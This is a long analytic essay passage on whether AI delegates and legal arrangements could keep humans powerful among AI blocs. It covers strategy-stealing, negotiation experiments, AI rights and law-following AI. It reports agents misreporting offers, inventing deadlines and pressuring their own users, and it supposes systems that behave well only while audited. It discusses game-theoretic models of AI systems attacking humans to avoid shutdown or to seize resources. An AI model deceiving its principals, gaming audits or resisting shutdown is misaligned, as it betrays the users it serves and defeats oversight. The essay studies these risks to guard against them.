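Delegates would have to compete with AI systems that serve nobody. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, writes that they could if, for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants to cover the land with factories can start building at once, while people might want to acquire the land and decide later what to do with it.

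The assumption supports an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does equally well, none should expect to end up with less than the AI, so people should keep about 99 per cent on average. By the same reasoning, people who start with 10 per cent should expect to keep about 10 per cent. Delegates would therefore help most if people had good ones before losing control of their resources.

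Christiano lists many exceptions. The most obvious is that alignment might remain unsolved, or might make AI systems much less capable. Another is that people are physically fragile, so an unaligned AI could threaten to make the Earth uninhabitable, and people couldn't make the same threat if the AI needed neither food nor air. People who care mostly about their own lifetimes will also invest less in long-run influence than an AI that cares only about the distant future, though Christiano thinks this may give the AI only a one-time advantage. In the discussion below the post, Christiano adds that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought at the time that it was a good idea.

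Merging, which Dai suspects is closed to systems under human control, would be another strategy that people couldn't copy.

Dai also makes the more basic objection that a delegate that lets people correct it has to respect some of their mistakes, which a rival that serves nobody can exploit. Christiano replies that a user who heard that car companies are profitable wouldn't tell a delegate to start one. The instruction would be more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai answers that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment, and suspects him of relying on narrow instructions to argue that delegates are safe and on broad ones to argue that they are competitive. Christiano says the narrow tasks belong to a stage of training, and that the finished system would follow what people would want after reflection.

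This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the delegate's job very hard, because the delegate has to work out what people would want if they had thought for much longer. Delegates in experiments have had much easier jobs, such as selling a bicycle.

### Agents that buy and sell for people

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish and live music, and a purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. If a meal with both was worth $20 to the customer and cost $9, the customer gained $11. Paying $9 for a meal without the music meant losing $9.

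When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. Agents that had to search did worse, and longer lists of results usually made their choices worse. With Claude Sonnet 4, customers' total gains fell by 65 per cent when the list grew from 3 businesses to 100. Agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third, so a business gained more from answering quickly than from offering a better meal.

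The customers in this market were synthetic, so nobody could notice a bad purchase. The experiment also compared whole markets that ran on different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a customer with a weak agent deals with a business that has a strong one.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested such mismatches by having agents haggle over real products, from electronics to houses, in simulated sales. The buyer's agent had a budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Three weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself. When the weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they took in 7 to 14 per cent less than it did as a seller. These figures cover only 39 sales that every pairing completed, and again there were no human users to ask.

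### A market with real owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The employees' agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack channels without consulting them. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Anthropic afterwards gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had made from sales and minus what it had spent.

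Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, everyone had the stronger model, Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Employees didn't learn which version was real until after they completed a survey. They then exchanged the goods from that version, in which agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were substantial. The same buyer paid $65 for one broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

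People with Haiku didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could easily be chance. The results were also hard to compare because the agents had bought and sold different things in each market.

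The real market used Opus for everyone, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they traded with colleagues, which probably made the market friendlier than most. A weaker agent might do worse against a business trying to exploit it.

### A delegate that misreads its principal

One Project Deal participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had correctly guessed his taste but had no information about what he owned. The interviews with participants took less than ten minutes, and the agents couldn't ask them questions later.

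In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could also consult a user, in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games. Agents with an active user won 13.7 per cent more on average. Agents that consulted the user only at the start achieved about half of that gain. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a line such as "I'll leave it to you". An AI model played the user, so it is unclear how well busy or impatient people would do.

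Common measures of success can also fail to show that an agent has misread its principal. If an agent is judged only on whether it books a meeting, it succeeds even when its principal hates the time. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) addresses this in training small models by giving an agent full marks only for the time its principal likes best among those both sides can manage, and no marks for the one that best suits the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that agents bargaining for firms reached agreement in 99.4 per cent of cases when the seller made the first offer. But they took so long that, once delay was counted, they achieved only about 66 per cent of the possible value, compared with 93 per cent for a theoretically rational pair.

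Delegates would find it harder to consult the people they represent if blocs made important decisions in seconds. Christiano's idea of flexible influence helps, because a delegate can acquire money or land without knowing exactly what those people will want to do with it. But negotiation also involves giving things up, and a delegate that trades farmland for computing power has already decided part of what their future will look like.

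### A delegate that serves its developer

A company that builds delegates could train them to favour its own interests, for instance by steering customers towards its business partners. The trading experiments did not test for this. Bansal and colleagues note that customers' losses in their experiment came from agents' mistakes, with no conflict of interest between agent and user.

The nearest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who found that agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of games. Agents misreported offers, claimed to have made counteroffers they hadn't, and invented deadlines. One agent told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour didn't improve the results and no developer profited from it, so it looks more like a malfunction than disloyalty. But the users couldn't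 see the agents' conversation with each other, and a person in that position would also have trouble detecting disloyalty.

Competition can protect users from a delegate that cheats them, but only if they notice the cheating and switch to another company's. The Project Deal participants missed differences of more than 10 per cent of the average price. A delegate that quietly diverted 1 per cent of each purchase to its developer would be much harder to catch. If 100 million people each spent $1,000 a year through it, the developer would collect $1 billion a year and each user would lose $10.

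Auditors could detect bias more easily than individual users by running the same negotiation thousands of times and changing only whether the developer had a stake in the outcome. A 1 per cent bias would show up in the averages. This would work for shopping, where the same situation comes up often, but a delegate might negotiate the division of a continent's electricity only once. A capable system might also recognise an audit and behave well during it. In either case, auditors would need to examine how the developer had trained the system as well.

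### A delegate that meets a stronger one

There is good evidence that weaker agents get worse deals, but how much this matters depends on whether the losses accumulate. Paying 2 per cent too much for a car once is a nuisance. But people whose delegate lost 2 per cent of their resources to stronger rivals every year would have about half left after 34 years.

Some of the weak agents' losses would be easy to prevent. In the haggling experiment, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases, but a bank can refuse any payment above a limit, whatever the agent has agreed to. Some buyers' agents revealed a large budget when sellers asked, then paid more than the list price. Developers can train agents to keep budgets secret. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that bargain for a user, estimates how much the user loses when the agent discloses the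 worst price the user would accept.

People can benefit from a stronger agent on the other side. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each person valuing the colours differently. When some players let an AI delegate trade for them, the players who traded without help gained 21.6 per cent more, because the delegates proposed trades that benefited both sides.

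The chip game is less reassuring about a negotiation over who gets human property. Players could all gain from trading chips because they valued the colours differently. In haggling over a single price, one side gains only what the other loses, and AI blocs dividing a fixed supply of land would be in much the same position. The strategy-stealing assumption compares groups of similar size, so it gives no reason to expect that people whose delegate has a tenth of a rival's computing power could match that rival.

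### Concessions that the principal cannot check

A delegate might win terms that another AI system would consider excellent but that the people it acts for can't understand. For example, it might give up a tenth of their power stations in return for a rival bloc's promise to accept limits on how that bloc designs its successors. If nobody can follow the delegate's reasoning, the people it acts for have to either trust it or turn down what may be a very good deal.

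People would lose out if they turned down whatever they didn't understand. In the chip game, they could use an AI that advised them, one that commented on their own proposals, or a delegate that traded for them. They liked the adviser best (44 per cent, against 19 per cent for the delegate), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. With the other two, people often changed or ignored good suggestions. The researchers could tell the suggestions were good because they knew what each chip was worth to each player, but nobody would have comparable information about a treaty between AI blocs.

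In a comment on Christiano's post, riceissa distinguishes plans a person can understand from plans they can only evaluate. To evaluate a plan, someone might have several AI assistants look for flaws in different parts of it and then judge their reports, without understanding the whole plan. This would let people approve much better plans than they could understand unaided. The method fails if the assistants miss the same flaws as the delegate or have a reason to side with it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the designer and the checker.

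Principals could also limit themselves to concessions they can verify, such as possession of a port or a number of chips. This is safer but may mean giving up a lot. Suppose a promise they cannot check gains them 100 if the other side keeps it and loses them 300 if it is a trap, while a concession they can check is certain to gain them 40. The promise is the better choice only if they are more than 85 per cent confident that the other side will keep it. They would rarely have good grounds for that much confidence in a system far more capable than themselves, so in most such cases they should probably choose the concession they can check.

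### Who would have a delegate

Even excellent delegates would protect only the people they serve. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes inequalities in whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. These can reinforce one another. A company with 10,000 fast agents could make the first offer to nearly every customer while a small shop's only agent was still reading the requests. In the Microsoft market, making the first offer was a huge advantage.

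*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is to give everyone a basic agent. The other is to certify agents' abilities so that people can deal only with agents of similar strength. Certification would protect people in ordinary trade, but a weak party can't insist on an equally weak opponent if a strong bloc controls something the weak party needs. The paper also points out that agents might reduce other inequalities, particularly the power that online platforms have over their users. Even a mediocre agent might be a big help to someone who could never afford a lawyer.

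A person whose shopping agent gets fair prices is still a bystander to the balance of power if that agent has no say over what the major blocs do. Billions of personal agents could try to act together, but if their combined strength were 10 beside three blocs with 30 each, they would be as dispensable as humans were in the coalition models. To be members of the balance through delegates, people would need some control over a bloc. Each person would probably have to share that control with millions of others, and somebody would have to decide whose instructions the bloc followed when people disagreed.

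A balance of power among AI systems could therefore exclude all humans, if no person's wishes affect what any bloc does, or most humans, if the blocs faithfully serve a few owners or officials. The inhabitants of the Congo after 1885 were excluded in the second way. The powers recognised Leopold as their sovereign, but he didn't act for them.

Intent alignment would prevent AI systems from excluding all humans, but not from excluding most of them. A perfectly obedient delegate would help its owner dispossess other people if the owner wanted that. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to give most people a say in Kokotajlo's world of about ten minds.

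For people without power, daily life could feel much the same whether the AI blocs served owners and officials or no human at all, but their prospects would differ. Owners and officials have relatives, disagree about politics and eventually die, and some would probably want to share control more widely. Elites have extended the vote before, for both selfish and generous reasons. If the blocs served no human, there would be no people in control who could decide to share it.

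## Legal and political proposals for making humans full members

Owners and officials who wanted to share control with everyone else would have to do it in a way that their successors, and the AI systems themselves, could not easily reverse. Full membership for humans, the strongest form of protection, has five parts that an observer could check:

- Enforceable rights: if a bloc takes someone's property, a court orders it to give the property back, and it does.
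- Standing: people can bring the complaint themselves, without needing a bloc to do it for them.
- A say in the rules: humans can block changes that would weaken their protection.
- An enforcer: somebody can act against even the strongest bloc and has a reason to do so.
- Durability: the protection continues after humans have nothing left to offer.

Villagers on the Congo had promises under the Berlin Act but no standing. Small states have rights and standing under the norm against conquest, but they have no veto, and an enforcer protects them against only some attackers.

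### Living under the same institutions

The philosopher David Chalmers warned that powerful AI systems with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson replied in 2010, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that people already live at peace with foreigners whose values they don't share, thanks to trade, contracts, law and treaties. Different values can even help, since rich newcomers who prefer mountain views won't outbid you for a house by the sea.

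Hanson advised making the distinction between humans and AI systems matter less than other distinctions. He said the two should live intermingled, so that many alliances of shared interest include both. They should also use the same institutions to keep the peace between the groups as within them, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible.

Suppose a city has to divide scarce water between farms and data centres. If humans and AI systems jointly own both, each side of the dispute includes humans and AI systems, and cancelling the humans' water rights would hurt AI systems that depend on human partners. If humans own all the farms and AI systems own all the data centres, the dispute follows the clear dividing line that Grace feared.

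In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson added that courts should strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts, to help people who no longer have anything to sell. Through these contracts, older generations save for later and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Hanson argued that later generations would hesitate to break them, because doing so could unravel the contract law that their whole economy relied on. Of the five parts of membership, this proposal is strongest on durability.

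Hanson's proposal is weakest on giving humans a say. A reader of his post imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes machinery. The AI systems would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but people born later would have to buy their own. Ten billion humans would have about one vote in 10,000. To block such a change, they would need a veto, which is the kind of formal difference between humans and AI systems that Hanson wanted to minimise.

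### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting humans by giving AI systems rights. Under present law, an AI system is its company's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable system has a reason to prevent that. Each side also has a reason to disable the other permanently, since a weaker attack would invite retaliation.

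Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an aggressive one yields 1,000 instead of 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

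A right not to be shut down might not help much either. If humans respected this right but still made the AI systems work for them, humans might get 3,500 and the AI systems 1,500. The AI systems would accept because fighting would give them only 1,000, and humans would prefer this to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone. But such a deal needs more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no deal of this kind could solve the original dilemma. The AI systems might also doubt that humans would keep honouring the right when doing so meant giving up so much.

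Salib and Goldstein prefer rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an agreement to design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange earns each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

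This comparison makes trade look safer than it is. In the model, an attacker ends with a total of 5,000 no matter how long it has traded beforehand, as if it lost everything it had earned. A real AI system would probably keep its earnings. Past trade would then give humans no protection, and an AI system would refrain from attacking only while future trade was worth more than an attack. If it expected human help to be useful for only 1,000 more exchanges, it could expect to gain 3,000 from trading or 5,000 from attacking.

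Trade also doesn't remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack should still attack first. If trade is worth 50,000, that threshold rises to about 98 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Companies would be giving up AI labour they could have had for free, which would be good evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

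### Where AI rights stop protecting humans

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would restrain AI systems, but they exclude systems so strong that they would risk nothing by attacking humans and gain nothing by trading with them. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are that strong.

Salib and Goldstein expect many very capable systems to fall short of that level, because humans may keep a comparative advantage. The bargaining models showed that this advantage might be worth little. To keep AI systems from becoming independent of humans, Salib and Goldstein would bar the systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems a right to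 copy themselves freely and a general right to privacy.

These restrictions may be sensible, but they draw a sharp legal line between humans and machines, which Hanson advised against. The two proposals are hard to combine because AI systems could multiply and outvote humans if the same rules applied to both, but special rules for AI systems would give them all a shared grievance.

The model also treats all AI systems as one player. If there are several blocs, one that attacked humans could go on trading with the others. Suppose a bloc would gain 5,000 by seizing what humans have, and its future trade is worth 4,000 with humans and 3,000 with the other blocs. If the other blocs would keep trading with it after an attack, it would lose only 4,000, so it would attack. Humans are then safe only if the other blocs would punish the attacker by ending trade, which would raise its loss to 7,000.

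The blocs may not need contract law if there are only a few of them. Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggested that people often rely on reputation instead of contracts, because suing over a small purchase costs more than the purchase. Salib answered that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Three AI blocs would be such a group and might have little use for courts that also protected humans, while thousands of AI systems trading with strangers would have more reason to maintain those courts.

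### AI systems built to obey the law

Salib and Goldstein rely on the threat of AI systems losing money or trade. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that developers build obedience to the law into the systems themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates the proposal, says an agent should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the person it works for. The proposal builds on the long-standing legal principle that human agents remain responsible when they break the law on an employer's orders, which makes it harder for employers to profit from harming others.

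Obedient AI delegates would help their owners dispossess other people. Requiring delegates to follow the law would fix this serious weakness, and it could also replace some of the protection that people now get from soldiers who refuse illegal orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power.

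However, this protection depends on the law, and whoever controlled the legislature could legalise a seizure before carrying it out. The law also usually forbids theft without requiring bystanders to stop a thief. If there were three AI blocs, two could obey the law and still let the third rob humans. To protect humans in a balance of power, the law would have to require the blocs to defend them.

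Existing law has gaps too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers did not write laws for billions of AI agents making small decisions, and that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to these agents. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step.

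### Dividing power among four actors

*The Digital Gorilla* focuses more on who makes the decisions. It counts AI as one of four actors, alongside people, the state and businesses, because of what AI systems do, without claiming that they are persons. It traces five kinds of power among these actors: economic, epistemic (to do with knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. This is more useful than a single measure of strength, such as a count of weapons, because a bloc with few weapons could still control most of what people read.

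The proposal assumes a liberal-democratic state that can distribute power. If AI systems ran the police, the tax office and the news, the state would be using AI to check AI. Buying the courts' and the police's systems from different developers would help only if those systems didn't collude.

### Giving everyone a share

Hanson argued in 2010 that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, even if others became far richer. Governments could extend this idea to people without savings by giving everyone shares in AI companies or in a public fund that owned those companies. More people would then benefit from what the AI blocs did.

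Ownership would protect people's income better than their influence. Suppose AI shares return 20 per cent a year and the economy grows at the same rate. Owners who spend 2 per cent of their holdings each year and reinvest the rest of their returns will become far richer, but their share of the economy will halve in about 40 years.

The form of ownership matters too. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Residents could vote against him but had no enforceable right to the full sum. Individual shares would give people a stronger legal claim, but their owners could sell them. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply.

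### Commitments made while humans can still say no

Humans have the most bargaining power while they can still halt AI development. Suppose halting it would secure them 40 units a year, while allowing it to continue would get them 100 if the AI blocs keep a promise to share and 10 if they don't. Humans should allow it only if they think the chance of the promise being kept is greater than one in three. AI developers who want to continue therefore have a reason to make the promise more believable, but only while humans can still stop them.

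The American constitution shows that such a commitment can last. In 1787, when the small states could still refuse to join the new union, they obtained equal votes in the Senate. The constitution forbids taking that equality away from a state without its consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. In this respect the small states are still full members in the strict sense, long after the large states stopped needing them. But the same government broke many treaties with Native nations, which had no votes in Congress.

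A lasting veto therefore seems safer than a promise of good treatment. Humans might keep physical control over whether a bloc could replace its AI systems with more capable ones. But the companies and governments able to make this commitment today may not be in control later, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a commitment trained into one AI system would survive in the successors it designed.

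### Who would enforce the rules?

Every one of these proposals needs somebody to act when a bloc breaks the rules.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Would it outlast humans' usefulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared institutions | Everyone who relies on the same law | Yes, unless AI systems can rewrite the law without humans |
| AI rights and trade | Courts, and trading partners who could withdraw | No |
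| Law-following AI | The systems' own training | Yes, if the training holds and the law stays fair |
| Four actors | The other three actors | Only if they can act without the AI they are checking |
| Wide ownership | Courts | Yes, if courts still enforce human title |
| Early commitments | Whoever holds the veto | Yes, if humans can still use the veto |

The common objection is that such laws add very little, because the enforcer has to be an AI that cares about humans, an AI that its makers have constrained to act for them, or humans who still have leverage. On this view, alignment already provides most of the protection in the first two cases, and in the third the law fails when humans lose their leverage.

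Hanson could reply that AI systems would defend humans' contracts to keep their own contracts secure, but this argument fails if AI systems can write new rules that cover only themselves.

A better reply is that law can coordinate AI systems that each care too little about humans to protect them individually. Suppose there are five AI blocs, one attacks humans, and stopping it takes 8 units of resources. Each of the other four cares enough about humans to contribute up to 3 units. None would act alone, so without a rule their concern might achieve nothing. If a law specifies when all four must act, and each trusts the others to follow it, each contributes only 2 units and humans are safe.

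Human governments have no enforcer above them either. Officials and soldiers enforce the law partly because each expects the others to. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that law can help rivals coordinate on peace. But ordinary people are among those officials and soldiers. If AI systems enforced the law instead, humans would have to rely on those systems expecting each other to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that even partial leverage could deter an attack, such as a shutdown system that might not work or a "dead-hand" system that would cripple advanced chip production after a takeover. If an attack would gain a bloc 20 units of value, a 10 per cent chance of losing 300 is an expected loss of 30, which outweighs the gain. Humans would still have to protect the system from the bloc.

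A legal text can't protect anyone by itself, but that doesn't make law redundant, because the same blocs with the same motives might defend humans under one set of rules and abandon them under another.

### When AI systems have goals of their own

Hanson designed his proposal for AI systems with values unlike ours, and Salib and Goldstein designed theirs for misaligned ones. Both proposals could work even if the systems did not care about humans, although Salib and Goldstein's works only while the systems still gain from trade or fear a conflict. Law-following could also work if obedience to the law reliably overrode a system's other goals, much as a firm may pursue profit within the law. But developers would have to train the system to obey, and this could fail just as their attempt to give it the right goals had.

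The four-actor proposal and wide ownership depend on institutions that can still make AI systems comply. Neither would restrain a bloc that could safely ignore the courts. The two proposals would be more useful if AI systems reliably served people, because they would then help determine which people.

Early commitments could work with misaligned systems if they rested on something those systems could not undo. Humans might, for example, require every advanced chip factory to depend on human staff, and send inspectors to check. An AI bloc's goals would matter less while that dependence lasted, but the bloc would have a strong reason to build a secret factory.
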